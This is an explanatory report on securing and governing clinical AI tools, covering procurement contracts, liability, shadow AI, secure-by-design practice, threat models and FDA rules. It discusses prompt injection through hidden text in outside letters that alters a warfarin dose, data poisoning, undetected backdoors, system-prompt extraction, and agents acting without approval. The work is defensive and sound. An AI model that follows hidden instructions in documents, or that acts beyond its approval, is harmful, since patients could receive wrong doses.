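A hospital has the best chance of getting these powers before it buys a tool. The council's guide is voluntary and covers only tools from outside companies. It divides a tool's life into seven phases, and the last column of the table applies them to the discharge tool.

| Phase | What the hospital does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Justification | Defines the problem, asks whether it needs AI, sets the impact level | Consider a template that copies medicines from the record |
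| 1. Vendor evaluation | Asks about training data, security and suppliers | Request test results for hidden text in letters |
| 2. Contract | Negotiates rights and duties | Secure notice of model changes and access to logs |
| 3. Introduction | Writes a threat model, tests the tool, trains staff | Try hostile letters on invented patients, then start on one ward |
| 4. Monitoring | Tracks performance and retests after updates | Repeat the 100 discharges |
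| 5. Incident response | Contains the problem and investigates with the vendor | Shut out outside letters and find affected patients |
| 6. Retirement | Moves its data and has the vendor delete its copies | Prepare for the developer to withdraw the model |

A tool's impact level determines how much work goes into these phases. A failure of a low-impact tool, such as email autocomplete, doesn't affect care, and users notice it easily. A medium-impact tool supports decisions, but people review all its output. High-impact tools strongly influence important decisions, for example by sorting emergency patients by urgency. Critical tools, such as software that controls a ventilator or makes a diagnosis that no physician reviews, act largely on their own and could cause serious harm or death. The council wants basic questions for every vendor, more questions for medium- and high-impact tools, and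 a full evaluation for critical tools.

A tool's level can change after the hospital has bought it. If the vendor of the discharge tool later adds a function that places medication orders, the medium rating and the old evaluation no longer cover what the tool can do. The council advises that AI should recommend medication changes but not carry them out.

### The sample contract

In the council's sample contract, the vendor must describe every planned change, including changes to the model, at least 30 days ahead and install it in a test environment first. The hospital may delay or reject an update that fails its tests, and the vendor must help it return to the previous version if an update makes the tool worse. In the overnight example, the vendor could give 30 days' notice of every change only if its own contract with the developer gave it enough warning. The council also recommends 12 to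 18 months' notice before a product is discontinued, which depends on the developer in the same way.

The vendor must report a critical incident within two hours and any other incident within 24 hours, and must provide logs and help with the investigation at no extra charge. A weakness that the vendor's own engineer finds before anyone exploits it may not count as an incident. Another clause requires the vendor to retest the model after a new weakness is identified and give the hospital the report, but it sets no deadline. A hospital could close this gap by requiring the vendor to report within a day any known weakness that might change a diagnosis, dose or order.

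The hospital owns the tool's inputs and outputs, and the vendor may not train any model on them without written consent. This clause mainly protects privacy, but it also limits data poisoning, because false records planted at one hospital can't reach other hospitals through a shared model unless someone agreed to the training.

The sample confidentiality clause could stop a hospital from warning others about security weaknesses. It treats security assessments and performance benchmarks as confidential, with a suggested period of five years after the contract ends. A vendor might argue that this includes the hospital's own attack tests. The contract protects reports to regulators but doesn't mention warnings to other hospitals, so a hospital should ask for an exception that allows them.

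The same council has a separate model contract for medical devices. According to the trade magazine 24x7, its second version separates the responsibilities of hospital and manufacturer more clearly than the first, from 2022.

### What a small clinic can obtain

A clinic with four physicians that pays $6,000 a year for a note-writing tool can't expect the vendor to hold back an update for it. Its choice is usually to accept the standard terms or buy another product. The council acknowledges that vendors use one-sided contracts to shift risk to customers, and suggests that small and rural organisations focus on a short set of basic questions.

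An American clinic can insist on a business associate agreement, the privacy contract that HIPAA requires before a vendor handles patient data, but it will probably have to sign the vendor's version. The clinic can reasonably ask for what the vendor already prepares for all customers, such as release notes, an independent security audit and a contact for reporting errors. It should also look for a setting that keeps its data out of training, and for terms that let it export its records and cancel. It probably can't get two-hour incident notices, a private test environment or a right to reject updates.

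The clinic's choice of tool therefore matters more than its negotiating skill. A clinic that can't control updates is safer with a tool that only drafts text than with one that can also send prescriptions. After each release note, a physician could test the tool on five invented patients in less than an hour. Several clinics could also negotiate together, or use a tool under a larger hospital's contract.

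Bettelheim reports that rural hospitals and clinics, which have tight budgets and overworked staff, may need AI most and could be especially vulnerable. States are spending federal rural health money on AI, and some, including Utah and Missouri, are also paying attention to risk management and security training. Shared testing would be a sensible use of this money, because one team could test a product for every clinic in the state that uses it.

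### When a manipulated tool harms a patient

Suppose the patient on warfarin has a serious bleed after a hidden sentence changed her dose to 5 mg in a draft that the physician then signed. The attacker is to blame but may never be found. The patient could sue the physician, the hospital, the vendor and perhaps the model developer.

In the United States, a malpractice claim against the physician depends on whether he took as much care as a reasonably careful colleague would have. Barrit's experiment might help him, since most of the physicians in it also followed bad advice. The patient's lawyer would reply that the right dose was in the ward's medication record and that the tool came with instructions to review every draft. A hospital is normally liable for the negligence of its employees. It could also be at fault itself, for example if its security staff knew about the flaw and never told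 the wards.

The claim against the vendor is harder to predict. Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness, but American courts have disagreed on whether software is a product. A court would also have to decide whether following a hidden instruction makes a tool defective, and whether the attacker's crime or the physician's signature relieves the vendor of responsibility. Courts do not seem to have answered these questions for a manipulated clinical AI system, perhaps because nobody has documented such an attack on a patient. The model developer is further removed than the vendor and may not know that anyone uses its model for discharge summaries.

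The EU's 2024 product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, even if it runs on the maker's servers. A maker can't pay an injured person less because a third party, such as an attacker, contributed to the harm. The patient still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, though a court may presume these when they are excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons. How courts will apply these rules to an injected instruction is unknown.

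The hospital's contract with the vendor determines how the two divide the cost of a patient's claim. It doesn't limit the claim itself, because the patient isn't a party to the contract. Suppose a court orders the hospital to pay $1 million, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at $200,000. Even if a flaw in the vendor's tool caused the whole loss, the hospital and its insurer pay the other $800,000.

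The council advises against inappropriate caps on damages for patient harm, but its sample clause capping damages makes no exception for such harm. The cap doesn't apply to breaches of confidentiality or data security, infringement of intellectual property, gross negligence, wilful misconduct or privacy violations. A hospital could argue that the hidden sentence was a breach of data security, or that a vendor which knew about the flaw and kept quiet was grossly negligent. Adding patient injury to the exceptions would be safer. The council states that its samples aren't legal advice, so a lawyer should draft the clause.

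Another sample clause requires the vendor to cover claims arising from the tool's output, but only if the hospital used the tool properly. The hospital covers claims arising from misuse. If the instructions require physicians to review every draft, a vendor could argue that missing any wrong dose is misuse. That argument is fair when a physician signs without reading, but much less so when a careful reader would probably have missed the error too. The contract could exclude failure to notice a hidden manipulation from its definition of misuse.

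If an agent placed the wrong order without anyone's approval, the vendor could still point out that the hospital had given the agent permission to place orders, even though no physician had signed this one.

### Tools that nobody approved

A hospital can't change, restrict or stop a tool it doesn't know about. On 23 September 2024, an Otter agent recorded a meeting at an Ontario hospital that had never approved the product. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) traces the recording to the account of a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had used a private email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organiser never removed him from the invitation. When he installed Otter on his own device 15 months after leaving, the tool found the meeting in his personal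 calendar and joined it.

Staff noticed when the tool emailed them a summary. The transcript contained patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. The hospital told everyone on the mailing list to delete the email, and 53 of the 65 confirmed they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 seemed to have left. The hospital also told the former physician to ask Otter to delete the recording, but he didn't respond. The regulator said the hospital should have sent Otter its own request.

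The hospital then blocked Otter and similar tools on its network, banned unapproved AI tools for work and updated its training. The network block works only on site and the ban applies only to staff, so neither would have stopped this recording, which came from a former physician's personal account. Two of the regulator's recommendations would have addressed the actual causes: a virtual lobby where the host admits each participant, and an audit of how the hospital withdraws access, including calendar invitations, when people leave.

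In Imprivata's 2026 survey, 72% of the 250 US leaders reported AI deployments without formal IT approval. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* has the figure in its headline, but adds in the text that this happens "occasionally". Gliadkovskaya (2026) writes "at least sometimes" in *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval*. The figure doesn't show that most AI tools lack approval, or that 72% of organisations routinely skip it.

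It is also unclear which tools the figure covers. TechTarget applies it to AI agents, but 72% was also the share of organisations that were piloting agents or had them in production. If the figure referred only to agents and was based on all 250 leaders, practically every organisation with an agent would have had an unapproved one. Gliadkovskaya's "AI tools or agents" is more plausible. The sponsor also has an interest in the result, since Imprivata (2026) introduced a product in March that controls what AI agents can access.

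Other surveys, also from companies with something to sell, suggest that written rules often fail in practice. Help Net Security's *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (2026) reports on a survey by Paubox, which sells secure email to health care organisations. Nearly nine in ten leaders said that security or compliance staff always or usually review AI-written code before it handles patient data. Seven in ten had nevertheless found an AI-built tool handling such data without IT's knowledge, which is possible because staff can review only what somebody submits. In a survey of larger organisations in all sectors, Delinea (2026) found that 99.7% had a policy on what data AI may access, while 76% of employees said they had bypassed the approval process at some point.

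Physicians still have the same notes to write after a ban, and a firewall can't stop somebody from using a personal phone on a mobile network. Heavy penalties may also discourage people from admitting a mistake. The Ontario hospital mentions personal fines of up to $200,000 in its training, and an employee who has pasted a patient's history into the wrong tool might not report it. The hospital would then lose the chance to get the data deleted.

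An approved tool removes much of the temptation to use an unapproved one, and it gives the hospital a contract, a log and somebody to call. The Ontario regulator released guidance in January 2026 on how to adopt AI note-writing tools responsibly, according to DWW's *New guidance released on use of AI scribes by health information custodians*. Some physicians would probably welcome a short list of approved products. IAPP's *Ontario's IPC covers potential risks, guardrails as AI meets health care* cites a survey in which about a third wanted help identifying and vetting products. The approved tool has to be nearly as quick as the free one, or people will go back to using the free one on their phones.

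An inventory shows the hospital which AI tools it has to control. The council suggests looking for network traffic to known AI services, searching software lists for AI components and checking the hospital's devices against the FDA's list of AI-enabled ones. These searches also find AI that vendors sometimes add to scanners or record systems through ordinary updates. They won't find a tool on a private phone, so the hospital also needs an easy way for staff to report one without fear of punishment. For each tool, the inventory should record the version, the data it can reach, the vendor's emergency contact and the person at the hospital who can switch it off at night.

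## Building a tool securely from the start

A hospital can keep outside letters away from its discharge tool only if the vendor has built a setting for that, and it can trace a wrong dose only if the software has saved the prompt. The vendor makes most of these choices before it has any customers, and some of them are very expensive to change later.

### The 2023 guidance

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and agencies from several allied countries set out the idea of secure by design in April 2023 and expanded it that October in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. They argued that software makers had long relied on fixing flaws after the sale and left customers to install the fixes at their own expense. By removing a weakness themselves, a few makers can spare millions of customers, many of them short of time and skilled staff, from each having to work around it.

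The guide has three principles. Makers should take ownership of their customers' security and judge their work by what happens to customers rather than by the effort they put in. They should be open about weaknesses and publish complete and accurate records of them. Senior executives should lead the effort, since they decide whether security comes before new features and an early release. CISA and its partners also warn against treating published flaws as a bad sign, because a high count can also result from thorough testing.

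Security by design includes making a product secure by default, meaning that it is safe to use with its original settings and the customer pays nothing extra for the protection, as with seat belts in a new car.

The agencies wrote that the three principles apply to all AI systems, although some practices may need changes. Later in 2023, CISA, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from 17 other countries issued separate guidelines for AI. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023), lists four stages: secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance.

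### What is current

CISA's programme was voluntary. According to Cybersecurity Dive, its biggest success was persuading more than 250 technology companies to sign a seven-part pledge covering areas such as multifactor authentication, default passwords and security patches. Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) puts the number at about 300 by April 2025, when Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who had helped lead the programme, announced their departures. More than a third of CISA's workforce left during 2025, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026). CISA has since moved its announcement of the October 2023 guide to an archive of material that may not reflect current policy.

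In early 2026 the White House budget office withdrew Biden-era software security requirements and left federal agencies to set their own according to risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*, 2026).

Some of the technical work has continued. In July 2026, CISA and its partners published a new minimum for what a software bill of materials should contain. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that the new minimum applies to AI systems and online services and adds ten data fields, including the author's signature. AAMI (2026), an American association that writes standards for medical equipment, announced in March that the FDA now recognises its report on the security of machine-learning medical devices.

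In *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Guidance Previews* (2025), the Health Sector Coordinating Council also promised health care its own secure-by-design guide. The guide would cover AI-enabled medical devices, with a classification of AI security risks and short briefs for developers, product managers and security teams. It was part of a series due by the end of March 2026, which has run late. The council released its guide to outside suppliers on 15 April and its governance guide on 1 June, according to its *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026). TechTarget's *New HSCC guidance confronts AI cyber risk, champions governance* reported at the time that more guidance would follow in the coming months. The secure-by-design guide does not seem to have appeared yet. When it does, vendors of drafting tools will have to adapt it, because it is about devices.

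Meanwhile, such a vendor can use the council's older *Medical Device and Health IT Joint Security Plan* (2024), which covers suppliers of health care software as well as device makers. The FDA helped develop this voluntary plan, which runs from the first concept through supplier management, design and testing to maintenance.

### The harm to prevent and the path of the data

A vendor redesigning the discharge tool from scratch should first list the harms it wants to prevent, in words a pharmacist could check. For example, no summary should leave the hospital with a dose that differs from the ward's medication record unless a physician changed it on purpose. "The tool must resist prompt injection" would be a worse goal, because a tool could ignore every hidden instruction and still copy a false dose from a letter. The list should also include a missing allergy, another patient's details in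 the text, and a tool that stops working on a busy Friday.

This step determines what the vendor promises customers, and those promises are hard to take back. If salespeople tell hospitals that the model writes the medicine list, hospitals will give up their own way of preparing it, and two years later the vendor can hardly remove the function.

The vendor then draws where each piece of text comes from and where it goes:

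1. Ward notes, medication entries and outside letters arrive in the hospital's record system.
2. The tool's search selects some notes and letters and labels each with its source.
3. The model writes an account of the hospital stay from them.
4. Ordinary software copies the medicine list from the medication record, without sending it through the model.
5. The physician edits and signs the summary.
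6. The summary goes to the family doctor, and may later reach another hospital as an outside letter.

With this design, a sentence in a referral letter can't change the patient's warfarin dose in the medicine list, because the model doesn't write the list. The drawing also shows that if a physician signs a summary with a false diagnosis, the diagnosis can come back a year later in a letter from a respected hospital, and another tool will read it.

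Labeling text by source takes little work at the start. If the vendor instead merges all the text into one block, its software can't later distinguish a letter from a ward note. To add the labels then, the vendor would have to reprocess all stored documents and retest everything that uses them.

### The threat model

A threat model describes in writing what an attacker could reach, change and gain, and what safeguards are in place. CISA recommends creating one tailored to the product during development. For the discharge tool, a first version could fit on a page.

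| Route | Harm | Control | Test | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in an outside letter | Wrong dose | Software copies the medicine list from the record | Run hostile letters and compare every dose | The account of the stay may still give the wrong dose |
| False statement in an outside letter | Wrong diagnosis, missing allergy | Draft marks whatever comes from outside letters | Run letters with an invented history | Physician believes the letter |
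| Forged entry in the medication record | Wrong dose, copied exactly | Software looks for a matching signed order | Alter entries in a test record | Attacker forges the order too |
| Search across patients | Privacy breach, mixed-up history | Records system ties each request to one patient | Ask for a second patient's notes | Staff file a note under the wrong patient |
| Change to the model or the vendor's instructions | New errors at every hospital | Fixed model version; two people approve each release | Attempt a release without approval | Backdoor whose trigger no test contains |
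| Flood of requests | No drafts | Limit on requests per user | Overload a test copy | Slower discharges |

The control in the top row protects the medicine list but not the account of the stay. If the list gives 3 mg but the account reads "continues on 5 mg", the family doctor has to guess which is right. The vendor could use software to flag every dose in the account that differs from the list, or keep doses out of the account.

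Flooding a tool with requests takes much less skill than causing a wrong dose. Goh and colleagues describe an attacker who repeatedly requests an extremely detailed report on the same scan, which uses up computing power that other users need. They suggest giving essential services priority when demand is high.

Hospitals need the table's last column to know which checks they still have to do, but a vendor may be tempted to leave it out when showing the table to customers.

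The threat model also records whose text the vendor trusts. If the engineers assume that everything in the patient's record is reliable, they will build the search, the prompt and the screen without checks. When that assumption is wrong, they have to rebuild all three.

### Default settings

The tool should arrive with logging switched on, no permission to write to the patient record, a model version that doesn't update automatically, and the hospital's data excluded from training. Software should delete invisible characters from every letter before the model reads it.

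The default for outside letters is harder to choose. Leaving them out would stop a class of attacks, but the draft could then omit a penicillin allergy that only the referring clinic knew about. A separate, clearly marked paragraph for outside information is probably the better default, with a switch to turn it off during an incident.

Many makers ship products with loose security settings and a hardening guide, a manual on how to tighten them. CISA and its partners write that these guides are often hard to find or assume a lot of expertise, and that some don't work even if the customer follows them. A clinic with four physicians is unlikely to read one. If a hospital loosens a secure setting, the software should remind the administrator regularly. Physicians don't need that reminder, because they can't change the setting and already see many alerts.

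Defaults are easier to loosen after release than to tighten, because hospitals will have built their routines around the looser settings. CISA and its partners point out that some customers avoid upgrades because they fear existing functions will break.

The vendor should also assume that attackers will read its instructions to the model. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment with ten models in which an attack over several turns of conversation raised the average success rate in extracting such instructions from 17.7% to 86.2%. The instructions should therefore not contain passwords, access keys or patient data.

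### What 300 clean tests mean

Suppose the vendor runs 300 different hostile letters through the tool and finds no wrong dose. The tool could still fail sometimes. If it failed on 1% of such letters, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and at higher failure rates the chance would be smaller. The vendor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials. One failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

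This calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. If the vendor runs ten letters 30 times each, it also has 300 results, but a letter that fails once will often fail every time. If every letter gives the same result on each run, the 300 results count as only ten trials, and the limit is 26%.

The limit also means little if engineers have adjusted the tool until it passed those 300 letters. Before development begins, the vendor should withhold some of its hostile letters from the engineers and use them only for the final test. Once engineers have seen them, the vendor has to write new ones.

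Even a perfect test of this kind does little to measure the risk from a determined attacker, who chooses which letter to send. Suppose 1% of hostile letters work and he can use the same product at another hospital. If he tries 300 letters there, he has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. He then sends only that letter to the target hospital, where it may succeed nearly every time.

In Sakib and colleagues' tests, attackers who could see each answer and rewrite their text succeeded far more often than those who only knew how the defence worked. The vendor should therefore pay testers who know the tool's defences and can revise a letter after seeing each draft, and should report how long they tried and what they achieved. A hospital can learn more about the risk from a skilled attacker from a result like "Two experts could not change a dose in 80 hours" than from the 1%, even though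 the result isn't a probability.

### When failure rates can be multiplied

Suppose the vendor puts two filters in front of the model, and each misses about 10% of hostile letters. Only about 1% will get past both, the product of the two rates, if a letter that gets past one filter is no more likely than any other hostile letter to get past the other. If the filters tend to miss the same letters, the share will be higher.

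If 900 of 1,000 hostile letters give the model an order and 100 only state something false, a filter that misses 2% of the orders and 80% of the false statements will miss 18 + 80 = 98 letters, or 9.8%. For two such filters, the vendor multiplies 9.8% by 9.8% and estimates that about 10 letters will pass both. But even if the filters make independent mistakes within each kind of letter, 80% of 80% of the 100 false statements, or 64, will pass both, which is more than six times the vendor's estimate.

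To calculate the combined miss rate of the two filters, the vendor has to multiply the first filter's miss rate by the second filter's miss rate among the letters the first one missed. Here that is 9.8% times about 66%, or 6.4%. An attacker who discovers the weakness will send only false statements, and 64% of those will get through.

Defences that work in different ways are more likely to fail independently. Software that compares doses with the medication record works equally well however an attacker words the letter, and fails mainly when the record is wrong. A physician's review is less independent of the other defences than it seems, because software that rejects doses outside the usual range lets through wrong but plausible doses, and physicians miss those too.

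Goh and colleagues propose four layers for language models: control over who can use the tool, screening of inputs, checks on outputs, and human approval of important actions. They want the layers to be independent, so that the failure of one doesn't compromise the whole system. The vendor has to test this independence by running the layers together on the same letters and counting how many get past all four.

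### Release and monitoring

Goh and colleagues recommend that hospitals start with clearly bounded functions and that staff escalate a failure in the final checks, not just reject the model. If a model passes every check of its origin and then behaves strangely, someone may have tampered with it in a way meant to avoid detection.

The vendor can repair software after release, but it can't take back a summary that a family doctor has already used. If it releases the tool to 100 hospitals that each discharge 30 patients a day and finds a fault after three days, 9,000 patients may have a faulty summary. Starting with two hospitals would limit that number to 180.

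After release, software can compare the medicine list in every draft with the medication record. The account of the stay is harder to check automatically, so a pharmacist might compare ten drafts a week with the full record. The vendor should also count blocked requests, letters with hidden characters and corrections by physicians, and combine the counts from all its customers. A hospital may take one altered letter for an accident, but a vendor that saw similar letters at 20 hospitals would not.

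If the vendor leaves prompts out of the log to save storage, it can't reconstruct them after an incident. Because the prompts contain patient data, the vendor and the hospital have to agree at the start how long to store them.

### How the tool should fail

How a tool should fail depends on what its patients would lose without it. AAMI (2026) gives an example in its announcement of a report on cloud computing. A wearable defibrillator can't rely on the cloud to detect a heart attack, because a lost connection could seriously harm the patient, but it could rely on the cloud to analyse past heart data. A physician can write a discharge summary by hand, so the discharge tool can safely stop when something is wrong. It could do so in stages:

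1. If a dose in a draft doesn't match the medication record, the software leaves that line blank and links to the record. Physicians have to fill in a blank, whereas they may accept a plausible guess.
2. If many drafts have mismatches on one day, the software stops using outside letters and alerts security staff and the pharmacy.
3. If the mismatches continue, the vendor restores the previous version, once tests have shown that it doesn't have the same flaw.
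4. If no earlier version is safe, the hospital turns the tool off and physicians use a template.

The hospital has to decide how many mismatches trigger the second stage. Suppose 3% of drafts have an innocent mismatch, such as when a physician changed a dose a few minutes earlier. With 30 discharges a day, a limit of three mismatches would cause a false alarm about every 17 days. A limit of five would cause one about every 18 months, but someone who altered three drafts on a normal day might not trigger it. The higher limit still seems acceptable, because the individual lines would be blank anyway.

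In the fourth stage, ordinary software can copy the medicines and test results from the record into the template. If this cuts the writing time from 15 minutes to ten per summary, 30 summaries take five hours by hand instead of seven and a half. The template shouldn't run on the same servers as the AI tool, or both may fail together. Staff should also practise with it, perhaps for one morning every three months, because some younger physicians may never have written a summary without AI.

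An attacker could send crude hostile letters just to trigger the fallback and slow the hospital down. This is another reason to make care without the tool workable. If that care is too slow, managers will be under pressure to switch the tool back on before anyone has found what triggered the fallback.

### Repair and retirement

CISA and its partners complain that makers often repair one flaw and leave similar ones elsewhere in the product. If the vendor's engineers respond to the attack on the warfarin patient only by deleting white text, an attacker can switch to tiny type, invisible characters or words inside an image. Moving the medicine list out of the model's reach protects the list from all of these. After the repair, the vendor should tell each hospital which drafts used outside letters while the flaw existed, so that staff can check those patients.

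Some products never get a security fix, so the hospital has to protect them by changing what surrounds them, for example by restricting their network connections. Zorz's *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (2026), an interview with Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven, gives this advice in its title.

The council's joint security plan notes that hospitals may use devices and record systems for 10 to 20 years or more, much longer than their operating systems are supported. Developers release and retire language models even faster. A vendor that fits its prompts, filters and tests closely to one developer's model will have to redo much of that work when the model is retired. It is cheaper to design the product from the beginning so that the model can be replaced.

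At the end of the tool's life, the vendor cancels the tool's logins and connections and deletes its own copies of patient data. It should give the hospital the logs first, because a patient may sue years after a wrong dose and nobody can recover a prompt that the vendor has deleted.

### What the maker should show

CISA and its partners write that no single document can prove a product is secure by design, so makers should publish several kinds of evidence. Different readers need different parts of it.

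| Reader | What the maker should provide |
|---|---|
| Hospital committee that chooses the tool | Threat model with remaining risks; number of test letters; results from testers who could adapt; miss rate for all defences together |
| Hospital security staff | Software bill of materials with the model's version; default settings and the risk of changing each one; how to switch the tool off |
| Ward managers and pharmacists | Which errors to look for; how the fallback works; results of the last practice |
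| Regulator, if the tool is a device | Complete test records and design documents |
| Physicians | A short notice on the screen where they sign |

The notice for physicians could read:

> **Before you sign this AI-drafted summary**
>
> The medicine list comes directly from the ward's medication record. The AI writes the rest from notes and outside letters, and false or hidden text in a letter can mislead it. Check every diagnosis, allergy and dose under "Outside information" against the ward record or with the patient. If a medicine line is blank, the doses did not match. Fill it in from the medication record. If you are unsure, call the ward pharmacist before you sign. Press "Report" if anything looks odd, even if you have corrected it.

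The notice omits the 1% limit because that number would not help a physician decide whether a particular draft is right. It includes a request to report corrected errors because a single physician is unlikely to recognise an attack, as Barrit's experiment showed. The vendor is more likely to recognise one if it receives many small reports.

Physicians may stop reading a notice that never changes. A vendor could test whether the notice works by giving 40 physicians drafts with planted errors, showing the notice to half of them, and comparing how many errors each group finds.

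### Cost, delay and false assurance

CISA and its partners acknowledge that secure design may raise development costs and that smaller makers may struggle to follow many of their suggestions. The council also warns of "considerable time and monetary investments" in its plan. The agencies expect makers to save on maintenance and repairs in the long run, but much of the saving goes to customers.

Suppose it costs the vendor $500,000 to build the separate path for the medicine list. Without it, physicians spend one extra minute per summary checking medicines. At 100 hospitals with 30 discharges a day each, the extra checking takes about 18,000 hours a year, worth $1.8 million at $100 an hour. The separate path would therefore save those hospitals $500,000 within four months. A small vendor with ten hospitals would need almost three years to save its customers the same amount, and it may not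 be able to charge them for it. Shared tools and test letters would help such vendors most.

Delay can harm patients too. While the vendor spends another six months on security, physicians go on writing summaries by hand and making their own mistakes, and no one has documented an attack on a clinical AI system that harmed a patient. This is a good argument for releasing a smaller tool first. A version that reads only the hospital's own notes and doesn't touch the medicine list needs fewer defences, and physicians could use it while the vendor works on the rest. The case for releasing the full tool early is weaker, because that tool would already contain the choices that are expensive to reverse.

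A more serious objection is that the label "secure by design" can give false assurance. A vendor could make progress on passwords, multifactor authentication and patches, as signers of CISA's pledge promised, and still sell a tool that follows instructions hidden in a letter. If the vendor advertises that tool as secure by design, hospitals may ask fewer questions and physicians may check less carefully. CISA and its partners say that products built this way will still have vulnerabilities. Publishing the remaining risks would make the label less misleading, but it would make the product harder to sell.

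Whether the approach reduces harm to patients remains an open question. Goh and colleagues say their recommendations need validation in real health care settings. Kearns came closer to a direct test by redesigning a report-writing application, but measured attacks on synthetic records.

A trial that counted successful attacks on patients would be practically impossible. Suppose attacks put a wrong dose in one summary in 100,000, and the safer design halved that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 4.7 million summaries in each group, which is more than 400 years of discharges for the hospital in the example.

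Ordinary dose errors are much more common, and copying the medicine list from the record should prevent many of those too. If copying the list reduced these errors from 2% of summaries to 1%, a trial with about 2,300 summaries in each group would be large enough to detect the difference, and one hospital could collect them in about five months. Such a trial could test whether this part of the design helps patients, but not whether it stops attackers.

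## What the law requires of makers

In the United States, the maker of a pneumonia reader must normally give the FDA a plan for dealing with security flaws before selling it, because the product is a medical device. The discharge tool probably isn't one, so its vendor can probably sell it without showing any agency how it handles hostile letters.

### Which software is a medical device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, unless an exception applies. In 2016 Congress created an exception for software that supports the decisions of health professionals. Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, a legal summary, explains the conditions. The software must not analyse a medical image or a signal such as a heart tracing. It must work with information about the patient or with general medical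 knowledge, such as guidelines, and its purpose must be to support a professional's decision. Professionals must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's current guidance on this exception, from 6 January 2026, is more permissive than the 2022 version, under which only software that offered a list of options could qualify, according to *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026). The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. Such a tool may still legally be a device, so the agency could start enforcing the rules against it without a new law.

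The FDA also used to consider automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much, when it judged whether a tool merely supports a professional. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the agency has removed automation bias and the urgency of the decision from that part of its guidance. Barrit's experiment, in which most physicians followed a misleading model at least once, is a reason to put automation bias back, but the experiment was published nine months after the guidance.

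The exception applies equally to fixed rules and trained models. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* notes that the FDA looks at whether the professional can understand the basis of a recommendation, whatever technique produced it. This test is reasonable for ordinary errors, but a tool that bases its advice on the altered referral letter and links to it could still pass.

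| Product | Probable status in the US | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia reader | Device, because it analyses an image | Very little |
| Tool that suggests treatments from notes and guidelines | Not a device if the physician can check the basis | Analysing heart tracings, or advising patients directly |
| Note-writing or discharge tool | Not a device if it only records and summarises | Adding a diagnosis or treatment that no clinician chose |
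| General chatbot | Not a device if its developer doesn't offer it for medical use | Advertising it for diagnosis |

The discharge tool is closer to being a medical device than the table suggests, because a model that condenses a week of notes has to select the important information. An agent that changes a warfarin order without approval would probably be a device, since it does more than support a decision. A general chatbot doesn't become a device when physicians ask it about a patient, because its status depends on the use its maker intended. The FDA can infer that intention from the maker's advertising as well as from the official product description.

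### The statute on device security

Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect 90 days later. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that includes software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to a cyberattack. A pneumonia reader that receives scans over a hospital network would normally qualify.

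A maker applying to sell such a device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale, including a procedure for receiving and disclosing reports of them. It must have processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure. It must fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular schedule, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. It must also provide a software bill of materials that includes commercial and open-source components.

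Suppose a researcher tells the maker that a faint pattern of pixels makes its pneumonia detector miss half of all cases. The maker needs a way to receive that report and has to decide how urgent the repair is. The statute doesn't define "unacceptable" or mention AI, and it seems to be written for flaws that a patch can fix. Retraining might reduce the misses from half of cases to a tenth, and the maker and the FDA would have to judge whether that is enough.

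Section 524B requires a maker to send the FDA its plan for handling security vulnerabilities and a software bill of materials, but it doesn't entitle hospitals to see either. These duties begin when a maker applies to the FDA to market a device, so a maker that sold its device before 2023 and hasn't applied for anything since doesn't have to file these documents. The FDA still has general authority over the safety of older devices. It may also exempt whole types of device from section 524B.

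### Guidance that makers may decline to follow

The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (3 February 2026) recommends threat models, security tests, diagrams of the system's structure, and information for users about the remaining risks. It covers more products than section 524B does, including devices that never connect to a network and devices that need no application. A maker may use another approach that satisfies the law. *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026), an article by lawyers in Bloomberg Government, points out that the guidance doesn't mandate any specific technical measure.

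In practice, makers have good reason to follow the FDA's guidance, because the FDA decides whether they can sell the device. Part of the guidance explains how to meet a binding regulation on quality management. Since 2 February 2026, that regulation has required makers to follow an international standard that makes risk management part of the whole production process.

Recommendations on AI are in a separate document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which the FDA published as a draft in January 2025. It lists seven risks that an attacker could create or make worse:

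- data poisoning
- copying a model or extracting details of its training data
- inputs designed to deceive the model
- leaks of training or patient data
- overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it copes badly with new patients
- bias against a group of patients
- gradual loss of performance as the input data changes

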